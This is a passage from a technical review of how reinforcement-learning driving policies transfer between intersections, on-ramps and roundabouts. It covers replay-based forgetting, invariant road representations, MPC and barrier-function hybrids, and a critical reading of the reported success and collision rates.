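The forgetting is partly due to how a Q-network trains. It learns from random samples of a replay buffer, a store of recent experiences. In the 2017 experiments, the buffer held 1,000 experiences and each new one pushed out the oldest, so shortly after a change of task it contained nothing from the previous task. Isele and Cosgun (2018) tested this explanation in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, using the same five tasks with 10,000 experiences of each. A network with a buffer of 1,000 experiences forgot earlier tasks, while one with an unlimited buffer did not forget and outperformed single-task networks that had the same amount of training.

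A car that keeps learning for years can't store every experience, so Isele and Cosgun added a small long-term memory and compared four ways of choosing what to keep in it. Keeping a random sample of all experiences so far prevented forgetting, as did spreading the stored experiences evenly over the situations the vehicle had met. Keeping the experiences with the largest prediction errors did not prevent it, and neither did keeping those with the largest rewards or penalties.

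The random sample works without any signal that the task has changed. Each experience gets a random number, and the memory keeps those with the highest numbers. After t experiences, a memory with room for B of them holds any given experience with probability B/t, however old it is. But a brief task leaves few samples in memory. After 2,000 experiences of right turns and 25,000 of the six-lane crossing, the even-coverage method preserved right-turn performance better than the random sample did. The error bars come from three runs with 100 test trials at each point, so small differences between the methods mean little.

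Later work with other algorithms also suggests that stored experience helps prevent forgetting. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trained a policy with PPO, which has no replay buffer, on four parking tasks that differed only in the angle of the space. The policy lost each skill when it moved on to the next task. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared PPO with soft actor-critic, which does have a buffer, on a similar sequence. PPO lost its earlier skills, while soft actor-critic kept them as long as enough old samples remained in the buffer.

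Replay doesn't always eliminate forgetting. *H2C* (2025) replayed a small set of selected samples in networks that predict other vehicles' paths, which reduced forgetting by 22.71% on average. Forgetting may also occur without a new task. In *MindDrive* (2025), extra rounds of RL cut a driving model's success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%, which the paper attributes to overfitting on recent experience. Joint training avoids learning tasks one after another, but it requires every task to be available from the start.

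### One minute of real traffic

Isele and Cosgun (2017), in *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*, added a small test with real sensor data. An automated vehicle with six lidar sensors recorded traffic at a T-junction without signals in Mountain View, California, while an observer in the car noted when a left turn would be safe. They trained on about one minute of the recording, during which about 20 cars passed, and tested on a separate recording from the same junction.

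The network could wait, which moved it forward in the recording, or go. If it went, the observer's label determined whether the trial counted as a success or a collision. A network that had first trained in simulation passed 90% success on the training data in about half as many iterations as one that had not. On the test recording, success levelled off at 80%. Isele and Cosgun attribute the lower test result to overfitting, which is hard to avoid with 20 cars. They could start trials at many points in the recording, but all of them replayed the same few gaps.

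Replaying a recording leaves out the other drivers' reactions. It also leaves out the turn itself, so a slow start or a badly steered path can't cause a failure. The network's decision counts as a success if it matches one observer's judgement of which gaps were safe. The network never controlled a real autonomous vehicle, although the paper's abstract describes the result as transfer to one.

Transfer from real data back to simulation was mixed. Training on the simulated left turn was faster when it started from a network trained on the recorded left turn. But the network fine-tuned on real data consistently timed out when it was used on the simulated left turn without further training.

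### Describing every intersection in the same form

The companion paper attributes the pattern of transfer largely to how the grid represents the road. A single-lane task leaves some cells empty throughout training, and on a wider road those cells contain cars. If that is the main problem, a representation that looks the same at every intersection should reduce it. Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021) built such a representation in *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

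Their representation describes only the ego vehicle's own path. It divides the next 50 metres into patches one metre long and gives four times for each patch:

- when another vehicle will first occupy the patch
- when the patch will be free again
- when the next vehicle after that will arrive
- when the ego vehicle will arrive.

Each time is a distance divided by a current speed. For example, a car that is 30 metres from the patch and travelling at 15 m/s will reach it in 2 seconds. The method caps the times at 10 seconds and scales them to between 0 and 1, so this car gives a value of 0.2. Patches that no other path crosses get the value 1. If two cars follow each other too closely for the ego vehicle to pass between them, the method treats them as one long vehicle. The input therefore stays the same size for any number of lanes or cars.

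Kurzer and colleagues trained one network on a crossing with one lane per direction, another on a crossing with three lanes per direction, and a third on both. Starting 100 metres before the intersection, each network chooses every 0.4 seconds whether to accelerate, brake or hold its speed. They tested each network for 1,000 episodes in each of thirteen SUMO scenarios. They compared the networks with a rule that accelerates when the ego vehicle and every conflicting vehicle would arrive at least 1.6 seconds apart. The table gives success rates in per cent.

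| Scenario | Trained on one lane | Trained on three lanes | Trained on both | TTC rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 99.2 | 91.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Crossing, one lane per direction | 87.4 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 100.0 |
| The same, curved | 80.4 | 83.7 | 81.2 | 96.0 |
| Left turn | 90.3 | 89.8 | 91.6 | 98.5 |
| Merging | 92.7 | 88.5 | 95.1 | 88.0 |
| Crossing and merging | 83.2 | 81.3 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
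| Crossing, three lanes per direction | 58.0 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 73.0 |
| The same, curved | 60.5 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 78.5 |
| Three-lane crossing, then another intersection | 52.8 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 85.7 |
| Following a car, slower traffic | 39.3 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 88.5 |
| Merging, slower traffic | 80.9 | 80.4 | 92.8 | 90.4 |
| Y-shaped intersection | 89.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 | 82.7 |
| Crossing, two lanes one way and one the other | 77.3 | 83.7 | 81.1 | 71.0 |
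| Mean | 76.3 | 84.2 | 85.8 | 87.7 |

These rates aren't comparable with the Honda results because the simulated drivers here never brake for the ego vehicle, and a near-collision also counts as a failure.

The network trained on three lanes averaged 84.2% over the twelve scenarios it had not seen, about the same as on its own. At the one-lane crossing it was 2.1 points behind the network trained there, whereas in the Honda experiment the six-lane network was 24.9 points behind the specialist on right turns. With this representation, training on a harder road largely prepared the network for an easier one. Transfer from the easier road to the harder one was poor, with a gap of 25.9 points.

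Kurzer and colleagues take their results as a strong indication that the representation is responsible. However, they did not train a grid-based network on the same scenarios. They also trained for much longer, five million steps, and used a replay buffer of 50,000 experiences, compared with 1,000 in the Honda experiment. Any of these differences could have contributed.

The representation also does not make a policy robust to changes in traffic speed. The network trained on the one-lane crossing succeeded in 99.2% of episodes when it followed a car. When the traffic was slower, it succeeded in 39.3% of episodes and had a collision or near-collision in all the others.

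The TTC rule beat all three networks in six scenarios: the one-lane crossing, its curved version, the left turn, the combined crossing and merge, the curved three-lane crossing, and the two intersections in a row. At the one-lane crossing, the rule had a perfect score, while the network trained on that crossing reached 87.4%, so poor transfer can't explain the difference. At least one network beat the rule in six other scenarios, including the merge. Rahmani and colleagues examined transfer involving merges separately in 2026.

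The rule succeeded more often than the network trained on three lanes, but more of its episodes ended in a collision or near-collision (12.3%, compared with 9.6%). The network more often waited until time ran out. When obstacles blocked the view, a network trained with such obstacles succeeded more often than the rule, in 87.5% of episodes compared with 84.1%.

### Unseen intersections in 2025 and 2026

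More recent experiments often use CARLA and give the policy camera images and lidar data, so its perception has to transfer as well as its decisions. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on three T-junctions and four four-way intersections, then tested it on one new T-junction and two new four-way intersections. As traffic density rose from half the simulator's limit to the full limit, the success rate fell from 73.1% to 60.6% and then 48.4%, and the collision rate rose from 19.6% to 38.8%.

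In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) used the same numbers of unseen junctions but left steering to a route-following controller. During training, the policy could get help from a rule-based driver when it was uncertain. It succeeded in 73.5% of trials at three-quarters density and 60.7% at full density, 5 to 7 points more than the same algorithm without help.

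Neither paper reports a score for its policy at the training intersections, or for a policy trained at the test intersections. The failures could therefore come from unfamiliar roads or from a policy that drives badly in dense traffic. Success fell as traffic density rose at the same three junctions, which suggests that traffic accounts for a good part of the failures.

Other recent papers use "layout" and "generalisation" to describe different tests. The four "layouts" in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) are arrangements of vehicles at a single intersection, and the policy trains on all four. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) reports up to 100% success as generalisation, but it retrains for each road type and tests on that same type.

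Tests in entire unseen towns are harder to interpret because many things change together. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three policies trained in one CARLA town averaged between 5.8% and 14.3% success in four others. A model in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) completed 94.4% and 84.3% of its route distance in two towns that were new to its driving component, compared with 94.0% in the town where that component had trained. But its perception component had trained on every town. In the town where it completed 84.3%, collisions and traffic violations also cut its score to about a quarter of what it would have earned for distance alone.

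If the test roads also appear in the training data, a model may score well partly because it has memorized the place. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) gives an example from a wide Boston intersection without lane markings. Two models whose training data included drives through it followed the same path as those drives, although nothing in the camera images marked that path. After training on data that excluded the test locations, one model turned right and drove off the drivable area, while the other drifted left but still scored 0.84 out of 1. This single example doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

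Later work also suggests that brief fine-tuning helps. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles* (2026) trained a model of human traffic at one intersection and moved it to another. One pass through the second intersection's data brought it close to a model fully trained there. This model supplies the surrounding traffic in a test, so the result doesn't show that an ego policy would adapt as quickly.

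Every specialist in the Honda table did best on its own task, but a policy trained elsewhere can sometimes do better. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) trained policies on two collections of recorded driving scenes, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, and tested them on both. Some policies trained on Waymo did better on nuPlan than policies trained on nuPlan itself, while policies trained on nuPlan did worse when tested on Waymo. The paper attributes this to the greater diversity of the Waymo scenes. That would fit the failure of the six-lane network, whose training task was difficult but always the same, although the two datasets may also differ in other ways.

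## From intersections to highway merging: a 2026 test of three controllers

The Honda networks controlled only when the car set off, and those of Kurzer and colleagues controlled only speed along a fixed path, so neither experiment tested a policy that also had to steer on an unfamiliar kind of road. Rahmani and colleagues, from Delft University of Technology and NVIDIA, compared three controllers, one of which steers by a learned policy. They trained two of the controllers with PPO at an intersection without traffic lights, then ran both on a motorway on-ramp with no further training.

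The first controller, pure PPO, is a single network that issues the driving commands. The second is a hybrid in which a network proposes a speed and an MPC does the driving. The third is the same MPC without a network. Pure PPO failed every merge, while the other two mostly succeeded. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the MPC is the main reason the hybrid could handle the new road.

### The control loop

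Hybrids of this kind date back to at least 2019, when *Learning When to Drive in Intersections by Combining Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* used an RL module to make the decision and an MPC to plan the motion. For motorway ramps, *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* (2020) found that an RL agent was less safe than an MPC and coped less well with traffic patterns absent from its training. An MPC's vehicle model doesn't change with the road, but designers have to write the rules for dealing with other drivers by hand, and they hope a network can learn that part instead.

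The 2026 hybrid repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. The policy receives 86 numbers. Eighty of them describe the ego vehicle and up to nine others by position, velocity and heading. The other six give the ego vehicle's speed, its progress along the planned path, the distance to the nearest vehicle, the distance to the nearest predicted conflict point, the number of visible vehicles and the time remaining.
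2. The policy outputs one number between −1 and 1, which the software converts into a reference speed.
3. A braking rule predicts where the other vehicles will go if they keep their present speed and heading. If the ego vehicle's planned path crosses one of these predicted paths and the time to the crossing point is below a threshold, the rule replaces the policy's speed with one that falls steadily to zero.
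4. The MPC looks for the accelerations and steering angles that best follow the reference path and speed over the next 16 steps without large or sudden commands. It applies the first pair, and the loop starts again.

The MPC predicts the vehicle's motion with a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. Over a time step T, a car at position (x, y) with speed v, heading θ and acceleration a moves to:

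x′ = x + v cos(θ + β) T

y′ = y + v sin(θ + β) T

v′ = v + a T

Here β is the small angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, and it depends on the steering angle. The heading changes faster at higher speeds and larger steering angles.

If each planning step lasts as long as one control interval, the MPC plans 1.6 seconds ahead, or 16 metres at the nominal speed of 10 m/s. Crossing a main road from rest takes about four seconds, so the MPC can't plan a whole crossing. The policy can make up for this because its training rewards depend on how the episode ends.

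The optimisation in step 4 limits acceleration and steering but ignores other vehicles. It would follow its path through another car if the braking rule hadn't already lowered the speed. That rule is also cruder than a normal TTC calculation. As printed, it calculates when the ego vehicle will come near the point where the two paths cross, regardless of when the other vehicle will get there. Rahmani and colleagues' "MPC backbone" is therefore a path follower plus a hand-written braking rule, and either could be responsible for a good result on a new road.

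The braking rule stayed on during training. In the earlier hybrid by Brito and colleagues, collision avoidance was turned on only for testing, so that policy learned to drive a vehicle that behaved differently from the one in the test. Adding the learned policy to the MPC raises the average time for a control step from 38.0 to 38.4 milliseconds, well within the 100 milliseconds available.

### The speed formula

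If α is the policy's output, the paper gives the reference speed as

v_ref = v_max + (α + 1) / 2

The fraction runs from 0 to 1 as α runs from −1 to 1, so the reference speed would always lie between the maximum speed and 1 m/s above it. A policy limited to that range could never use the reference speed to slow the vehicle down.

This is probably a misprint. The paper calls α a speed multiplier, which suggests that the plus sign after v_max should be a multiplication sign:

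v_ref = v_max × (α + 1) / 2

The policy could then choose any speed from a standstill to the maximum. With a maximum of 10 m/s, an output of −0.4 would mean 3 m/s, whereas the printed formula gives 10.3 m/s. However, the reward keeps increasing until the vehicle reaches 1.5 times the maximum speed, which the policy couldn't request under the corrected formula either. The software may therefore scale the speed in some third way, but readers would need to see the code to know.

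The measured success rates are valid whichever formula the software used, but the explanation for them depends on the formula. Rahmani and colleagues attribute the rates to the policy learning when to be assertive and when to hold back. However, under the printed formula, only the braking rule could make the vehicle hold back.

### Results at the intersection

The experiments used Highway-Env, an open-source simulator with simplified vehicle dynamics. The hybrid trained for four million steps in the densest traffic. Each controller then drove 1,000 episodes of up to 13 seconds at each of three traffic densities. The surrounding vehicles came from several directions and took no action to avoid collisions, so some crashes were unavoidable.

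In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of episodes that ended in success, and the number after it is the percentage that ended in a collision. In the remaining episodes, the vehicle left the road or ran out of time.

| Vehicles at the start | Chance of a new vehicle per step | Hybrid | MPC alone | Pure PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 94.8 / 5.2 | 89.4 / 10.5 | 83.4 / 5.9 |
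| 5 | 0.3 | 82.6 / 17.2 | 77.6 / 22.3 | 73.8 / 26.1 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 67.3 / 32.2 | 62.8 / 36.4 | 53.3 / 42.1 |
| All episodes | | 81.6 / 18.2 | 76.6 / 23.1 | 70.2 / 24.7 |

According to the paper's abstract, the hybrid reduced the collision rate by 21% compared with the MPC alone, which is a drop from 23.1% of episodes to 18.2%, or 4.9 percentage points. The 21% figure depends on the mix of traffic, because the relative reduction was 50% with two vehicles, 23% with five and 12% with ten. The reduction in percentage points was steadier, at 5.3, 5.1 and 4.2. In the densest traffic, the difference in collisions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), although the difference in success was significant. These significance tests treat each episode as a separate observation of one trained network, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the network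 again.

Nearly all the failures of the MPC alone were collisions. Only 0.3% of its episodes ended in a time-out or off the road, compared with 0.2% for the hybrid. Time-outs were therefore rare, although the paper's title refers to conservative driving and Rahmani and colleagues write that the MPC alone sometimes reacted so cautiously that it ran out of time. It may still have driven more slowly than the hybrid, but they don't report crossing times.

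Pure PPO had the lowest success rate at every density, but it wasn't clearly worse than the MPC's hand-written rule at avoiding other vehicles. With two vehicles, it collided in 5.9% of episodes and the MPC in 10.5%, and the difference over all episodes wasn't significant (p = 0.146). Much of PPO's shortfall in success came from its other failures, which Rahmani and colleagues describe as mostly off-road departures. These other failures occurred in 10.7% of its episodes with two vehicles, 0.1% with five and 4.6% with ten, so density alone can't explain the variation.

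Pure PPO also had the harder learning problem, since it had to learn to steer within the same training budget. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that more training or a better reward might improve it. They also report that the hybrid's training loss settled much sooner, but note that the two losses aren't directly comparable because the networks produce different outputs. The difference in settling time is therefore weak evidence about how fast each controller learned to drive.

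### Results on the on-ramp

In the merging test, the ego vehicle had to join a motorway from a ramp. According to Farama's *Merge*, the documentation for the simulator's standard merging task, the ego vehicle in that task starts on the main road and makes room for vehicles coming from the ramp. Researchers who want to repeat the test therefore can't use the standard task as it is.

Each controller again drove 1,000 episodes at each density. The table gives the percentage of successes and, after the slash, collisions.

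| Other vehicles | Hybrid | MPC alone | Pure PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 2 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Pure PPO drove off the road within the first few simulation steps of every episode. Its collision rate was zero only because it never reached the traffic.

With one or two other vehicles, the hybrid and the MPC alone both succeeded every time. With four, the MPC alone had a success rate 4.5 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). Adding the learned policy increased collisions on the merge by 37% in relative terms, compared with the 21% reduction at the intersection.

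Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the policy's speed adjustments, learned for traffic from several directions, interfered with the MPC's search for a good moment to merge. But the MPC they describe follows a path at a given speed rather than searching for gaps, and the braking rule applies when paths cross. A more direct explanation is that the policy's speed determined when the vehicle reached the motorway, and timing that worked in cross traffic gave slightly worse results at the merge than holding the default speed.

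### Whether the MPC carried the transfer

The results support part of Rahmani and colleagues' conclusion. A vehicle with a path follower and a braking rule stayed on the ramp and usually merged, while a network that had to produce every command did neither. The MPC also protected the vehicle from any mistakes by the hybrid's policy, since the hybrid never left the road.

But the MPC used alone had learned nothing at the intersection, so its success on the ramp isn't transfer of a learned skill. It received a reference path to follow on each road, and its bicycle model describes the car equally well on both.

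The hybrid's policy learned something at the intersection, but there is no sign that it helped with merging. At the intersection with ten vehicles, the hybrid's success rate was 4.5 points higher than that of the MPC alone. On the merge, the two tied at the maximum score with one and two vehicles, and the hybrid was 4.5 points lower with four. Both MPC-based methods transfer much better than pure PPO, as the abstract states, but comparing the hybrid with the MPC alone is a better way to judge the learned part.

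The experiment can't give a transfer gap either, because nobody trained a policy on the merge.

The merge was also an easier test. At the easy, moderate and hard levels, the intersection started with two, five and ten vehicles, while the merge had one, two and four. Vehicles also kept arriving at the intersection, whereas the paper gives only a vehicle count for the merge. The MPC alone gives a rough measure of the difference, since it didn't train on either road. Its success rate at the hard level rose from 62.8% at the intersection to 87.8% on the merge, a gain of 25 percentage points, compared with 16 for the hybrid.

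With only one other vehicle, many episodes may have needed no decision, because a car that has already passed the ramp or is far behind it can't get in the way. The speed of the motorway traffic also matters, but the paper gives only a nominal reference speed of 10 m/s. By the gap formula for merges, a vehicle that starts at 10 m/s needs a gap of 130 metres in traffic moving at 30 m/s, but only 10 metres in traffic moving at its own speed.

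### Why pure PPO left the road

Pure PPO left the road before gaps in traffic could matter, which suggests that the problem was its steering. A policy that judged gaps badly would probably collide or stop on the ramp instead.

Its inputs are a likely cause. The 80 vehicle features give positions as global coordinates, measured from a fixed point on the map, and include no lane boundaries or road curvature. If pure PPO received the same features, it could learn to steer at the intersection by associating places on the map with steering angles. On another map, the same coordinates refer to a different piece of road. The hybrid's policy also had global coordinates, but it only chose a speed, so it couldn't steer the vehicle off the ramp.

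Other designers give a steering policy more information about the lane. In *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included the distance to each lane boundary, the vehicle's heading relative to the lane, and the curve radius. A network with these inputs could in principle learn to follow any lane, although they didn't test theirs on another type of road.

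Evidence from racing suggests that a policy drives better on new roads when its inputs leave out coordinates. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026), a policy adjusts the weights in an MPC's cost function, which set how heavily the controller penalizes each kind of error. The researchers deliberately withheld track coordinates from the policy, giving it only the vehicle's local state and the next stretch of the reference line. They trained it on one circuit and tested it, without retraining, on simulated versions of Laguna Seca and Suzuka.

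A PPO policy of this kind improved total return over the paper's baseline by 63.7% at Laguna Seca and 55.8% at Suzuka. The policy was useful on roads it had never seen, unlike the hybrid's policy on the merge. However, the racing policy only had to follow a racing line more accurately on a road with a different shape, and never had to decide who goes first.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

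Rahmani and colleagues call for comparisons with other hybrids, tests in more realistic simulators, and experiments that separate the effects of the policy and the braking rule. The following additions to their design would address the main uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | Added experiment | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| How far the hybrid falls short of a merging specialist | Train an identical hybrid on merges with the same budget | The difference in merge success is the transfer gap |
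| Whether pure PPO failed at steering or at judging gaps | Train PPO to choose only acceleration, with a simple path follower steering | Good merges would put the blame on steering |
| Whether global coordinates caused the steering failure | Retrain pure PPO with positions measured from its own vehicle and lane | Staying on the ramp would put the blame on the coordinates |
| Whether the hybrid's policy chose useful speeds on the merge | Replace its output with random speeds and keep the braking rule | Success near 83% would mean that its choices hardly mattered |
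| Whether the merges required a decision | Run the MPC without the braking rule | Success near 100% would mean that most episodes needed none |
| Whether lighter traffic explains the high merge scores | Use five and ten vehicles on the merge, with new arrivals | A sharp fall would show that the original levels were too easy |

The second of these tests would probably be the most informative. The learned policy would still handle every encounter with traffic, with no braking rule to correct it, and would give up only the task at which pure PPO visibly failed. If that policy merged well, transfer wouldn't require an MPC, only a reliable steering system. The random-speed test would take the least work because it needs no new training.

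### Other hybrids on unfamiliar roads

A related experiment, *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025), includes both a specialist for comparison and a random decision-maker. It splits driving into two learned levels. A high-level policy selects a short manoeuvre, or skill, and a low-level policy carries it out. At every step, the low level solves a small optimisation whose constraints come from a model of the vehicle, but it does not use MPC.

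Those constraints use a control barrier function, a number h that is zero or more in every safe state. One could, for example, define h as the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a required minimum. The controller may choose only commands that stop h from shrinking too fast. In the discrete version that Li and colleagues use in their roundabout study, the rule is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state)

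With γ = 0.1 and 10 metres to spare, the next step must leave at least 9 metres. If the model is accurate and a command that meets this requirement always exists, h never becomes negative.

Ahmad and colleagues trained the skills at an intersection in the MetaDrive simulator and reused them for merging and for a roundabout. Vehicles succeeded in 96% of cases on each new road, compared with 99% for systems trained on that road from the start. The skills carried over well, but the transfer wasn't zero-shot, because a new high-level policy learned on each road when to use them. Every vehicle drove with the same cooperative policy, so none had to deal with vehicles using a different one.

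The retrained high-level policy may not have mattered much for merging. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced it with random choices, using skills trained for merging, vehicles still succeeded 94% of the time. The retrained policy's 96% is only slightly better than random decisions combined with safe low-level skills. At the roundabout, random choices succeeded 68% of the time, so the 96% there is much stronger evidence that the transferred skills and the new policy worked together.

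When a controller without barrier constraints replaced the lower level, success fell to zero for both merging and the roundabout and to 14% at the intersection. This agrees with Rahmani and colleagues that a model-based layer can account for most of a hybrid's performance on an unfamiliar road. It also shows why a hybrid's score is weak evidence of how good its learned decisions are unless researchers test the same lower level with random or fixed decisions.

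Adding an MPC doesn't always help, even on the road where the policy trained. In the roundabout study, Li and colleagues compared several designs, again in MetaDrive. PPO alone reached an average success rate of 67.50%, and PPO with an ordinary MPC beneath it reached 63.75%. Every success rate in the study is a multiple of 1.25 points, which is consistent with 80 episodes per rate. If so, the two designs differ by only three episodes, and the MPC may have made no real difference.

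Li and colleagues attribute the weak result to a mismatch between the layers, because the policy sets a single target while the MPC optimises a whole trajectory. Their full system turns the policy's output into a trajectory, tightens the permitted tracking error over time and filters the commands with a barrier function, and it reached 96.25%. The generated trajectories did not help by themselves, since a version with the barrier function but an ordinary MPC reached only 38.75%.

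At the Delft intersection, by contrast, the hybrid beat pure PPO by 11.4 points over all episodes. One difference is that its MPC was given a ready-made path through the junction and took only the speed from the policy, whereas in the full roundabout system the policy also chose the path's curvature. The fixed path may therefore have contributed as much to the hybrid's advantage over pure PPO as the MPC's optimisation did.

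## Policies trained on roundabouts or merges and tested on other roads

In their transfer experiments, the groups at Honda and Delft first trained policies at intersections. Three other groups started with a roundabout or a motorway merge. Each measured transfer differently, and whether a policy appears to have generalised depends largely on the measure used.

### A roundabout policy on the motorway

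Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safe, Efficient, Comfort, and Energy-saving Automated Driving through Roundabout*, trained three RL algorithms on a simulated roundabout, then tested the best one on a motorway and at a merge. They used Highway-Env, the same simulator as the Delft study. The algorithms were PPO, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). TRPO is an older relative of PPO that also limits how far one update can move the policy. DDPG estimates action values as a Q-network does but can output continuous commands. The policy mainly controlled throttle and steering directly, and had to drive the car from any of four entrances to a given exit.

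TRPO scored best on the roundabout, so Yuan and colleagues ran that policy on the two new roads without further training. Ten experts rated its driving from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). The table gives their average ratings.

| Road | Lane keeping | Car following | Lane changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Merge | 3.0 | not rated | 1.5 |

An average of 3.0 means all ten experts gave the top mark, and 1.0 means all ten gave the lowest. Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor lane changing to training on a roundabout, where lane changes were few and unlike those on a motorway.

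The lane keeping is more surprising, since pure PPO in the Delft study drove off the ramp within a few steps in every episode. The inputs may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues gave their policy its distance from the centre of the lane and the angle between the car and the lane, which mean the same thing on any road. They also rewarded it at every step for staying near the centre. The vehicle features in the Delft study included no lane boundaries or curvature. The studies also differ in other ways, including the algorithm and the training road, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results fit the idea that a steering policy transfers better when its inputs describe the lane.

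Car following may have transferred for a similar reason. One term of the reward is 1 − 3/TTC, which is positive when the time to collision exceeds 3 seconds and falls to −2 at 1 second. What a policy learns by keeping this term high on a roundabout also applies when it follows a lorry on a motorway.

The merge test is harder to interpret because Yuan and colleagues don't specify which vehicle their policy drove. If they used Highway-Env's standard merging task, the policy's vehicle started on the main road and never had to join a motorway. In that case, the 1.5 for lane changing measures how well it moved aside for merging traffic.

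### What expert ratings can measure

The experts rated each skill separately, which revealed a contrast between lane keeping and lane changing that a single success rate would have hidden. People can also notice hesitant or jerky driving that never leads to a crash.

But a three-point scale makes it hard to distinguish adequate from excellent driving. Yuan and colleagues report no expert ratings for the same policy on the roundabout, so the ratings can't show how much its driving deteriorated. They also didn't rate a policy trained on the motorway, which would be needed to measure a transfer gap.

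Ratings are also a poor way to detect rare failures. If a policy crashes once in 50 drives on average, someone watching five drives has about a 90% chance of seeing no crash. The paper's main text gives no collision rate for either new road, so the top marks for lane keeping are not evidence of safety. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the policy maintained good performance on both roads, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest possible mark for changing lanes on one of them.

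### How few collisions separated the algorithms

Yuan and colleagues did count collisions on the roundabout, where each algorithm drove 50 test runs. They converted the count into a score:

score = 1 − 1,000 × collisions / time steps

A higher score is better, although the paper labels it "collision rate". TRPO scored 0.73, PPO 0.68 and DDPG 0.43. If the 50 runs took about 5,000 steps in total, those scores correspond to 1.35, 1.6 and 2.85 collisions. The ranking would then be based on between one and three collisions per algorithm.

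The paper gives the number of steps only as more than 5,000. Collisions are whole numbers, so the smallest counts that fit the scores are two for TRPO, two for PPO and three for DDPG. In that case TRPO and PPO had the same number of collisions, and TRPO scored higher only because the formula divides by time and its runs took more steps, about 7,400 compared with 6,250. If the runs took 10,000 steps, the counts would be roughly three, three and six.

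Two collisions in 50 runs are compatible with a true collision rate of about 0.5% to 14% per run, so the test can't show which algorithm is safest.

Collisions nevertheless carry 48% of the weight in the overall score, which also covers lane centring, efficiency, comfort and energy use. DDPG came last only because of its collision score, which may be based on as few as three collisions. Without the collision term, DDPG would rank slightly ahead of PPO, and TRPO would still come first because it kept to its lane better and drove more efficiently.

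### Merging, exiting and other drivers' behaviour

Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, varied both the road and the drivers' behaviour. Their simulated motorway has either an on-ramp or an exit, and carries four cars driven by learned policies and 18 driven by simulated humans. A simulated human driver tries to merge or exit, and the cars with learned policies have to make room.

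The learned cars therefore never merge themselves. They choose between changing lane to the left or right, accelerating, slowing down and carrying on, and their task is much the same on both roads. Valiente and colleagues chose merging and exiting partly because the two are so similar. Transferring a policy between them is much easier than transferring one from an intersection to a merge.

The reward for each learned car combines its own interests with those of the vehicles around it:

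reward = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × others' reward

At φ = 0 the car is purely selfish, and at φ = 90° it considers only the others. Valiente and colleagues used an intermediate value tuned for the best overall result.

The simulated human drivers follow standard formulas for car following and lane changing, with settings for aggressive, moderate and conservative styles. One formula sets the minimum gap that a driver wants to keep. For two cars at the same speed, it is a fixed distance plus the speed multiplied by a time. At 30 m/s the three styles give:

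- aggressive: 1 + 30 × 0.5 = 16 metres
- moderate: 2 + 30 × 1 = 32 metres
- conservative: 6 + 30 × 3 = 96 metres.

By the earlier gap calculation, a car entering 30 m/s traffic at 20 m/s needs a gap of at least 55 metres behind it. Conservative drivers normally leave that much space, but in traffic with aggressive drivers, someone has to open a gap.

Valiente and colleagues trained policies for merging and for exiting, each with aggressive, moderate, conservative or mixed drivers, and tested every policy in all eight settings. Like the Honda experiment, this one includes a policy trained in each test setting, so it can measure a transfer gap. Some tests change only the road and others only the drivers, so the effects of the two changes can be measured separately.

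Policies did best in the setting where they had trained. Those trained on merging could also handle exiting, and vice versa, with various driver styles. The worst results came from policies trained among conservative drivers and tested among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues suggest that these policies had learned to rely on human drivers to make room. Policies trained among moderate or mixed drivers transferred better, presumably because they had encountered both drivers who yielded and drivers who didn't.

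In this experiment, changing the drivers could do more harm than changing the road. That conclusion depends on how similar the two roads are and how extreme the driving styles are. The aggressive setting lets a driver cut in even if the car behind has to brake at up to 12 m/s², which is harder than an ordinary car can brake.

*Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), a later chapter on the same system, gives more evidence of how much other vehicles matter by adding a test in which only one of the learned cars cooperates and the rest are selfish. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a crash in that test and in the group's comparison of different designs.

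| System | Aggressive drivers | Moderate drivers | Conservative drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deep Q-network | 31.2 | 25.4 | 14.0 |
| The group's earlier cooperative system | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| Full system | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
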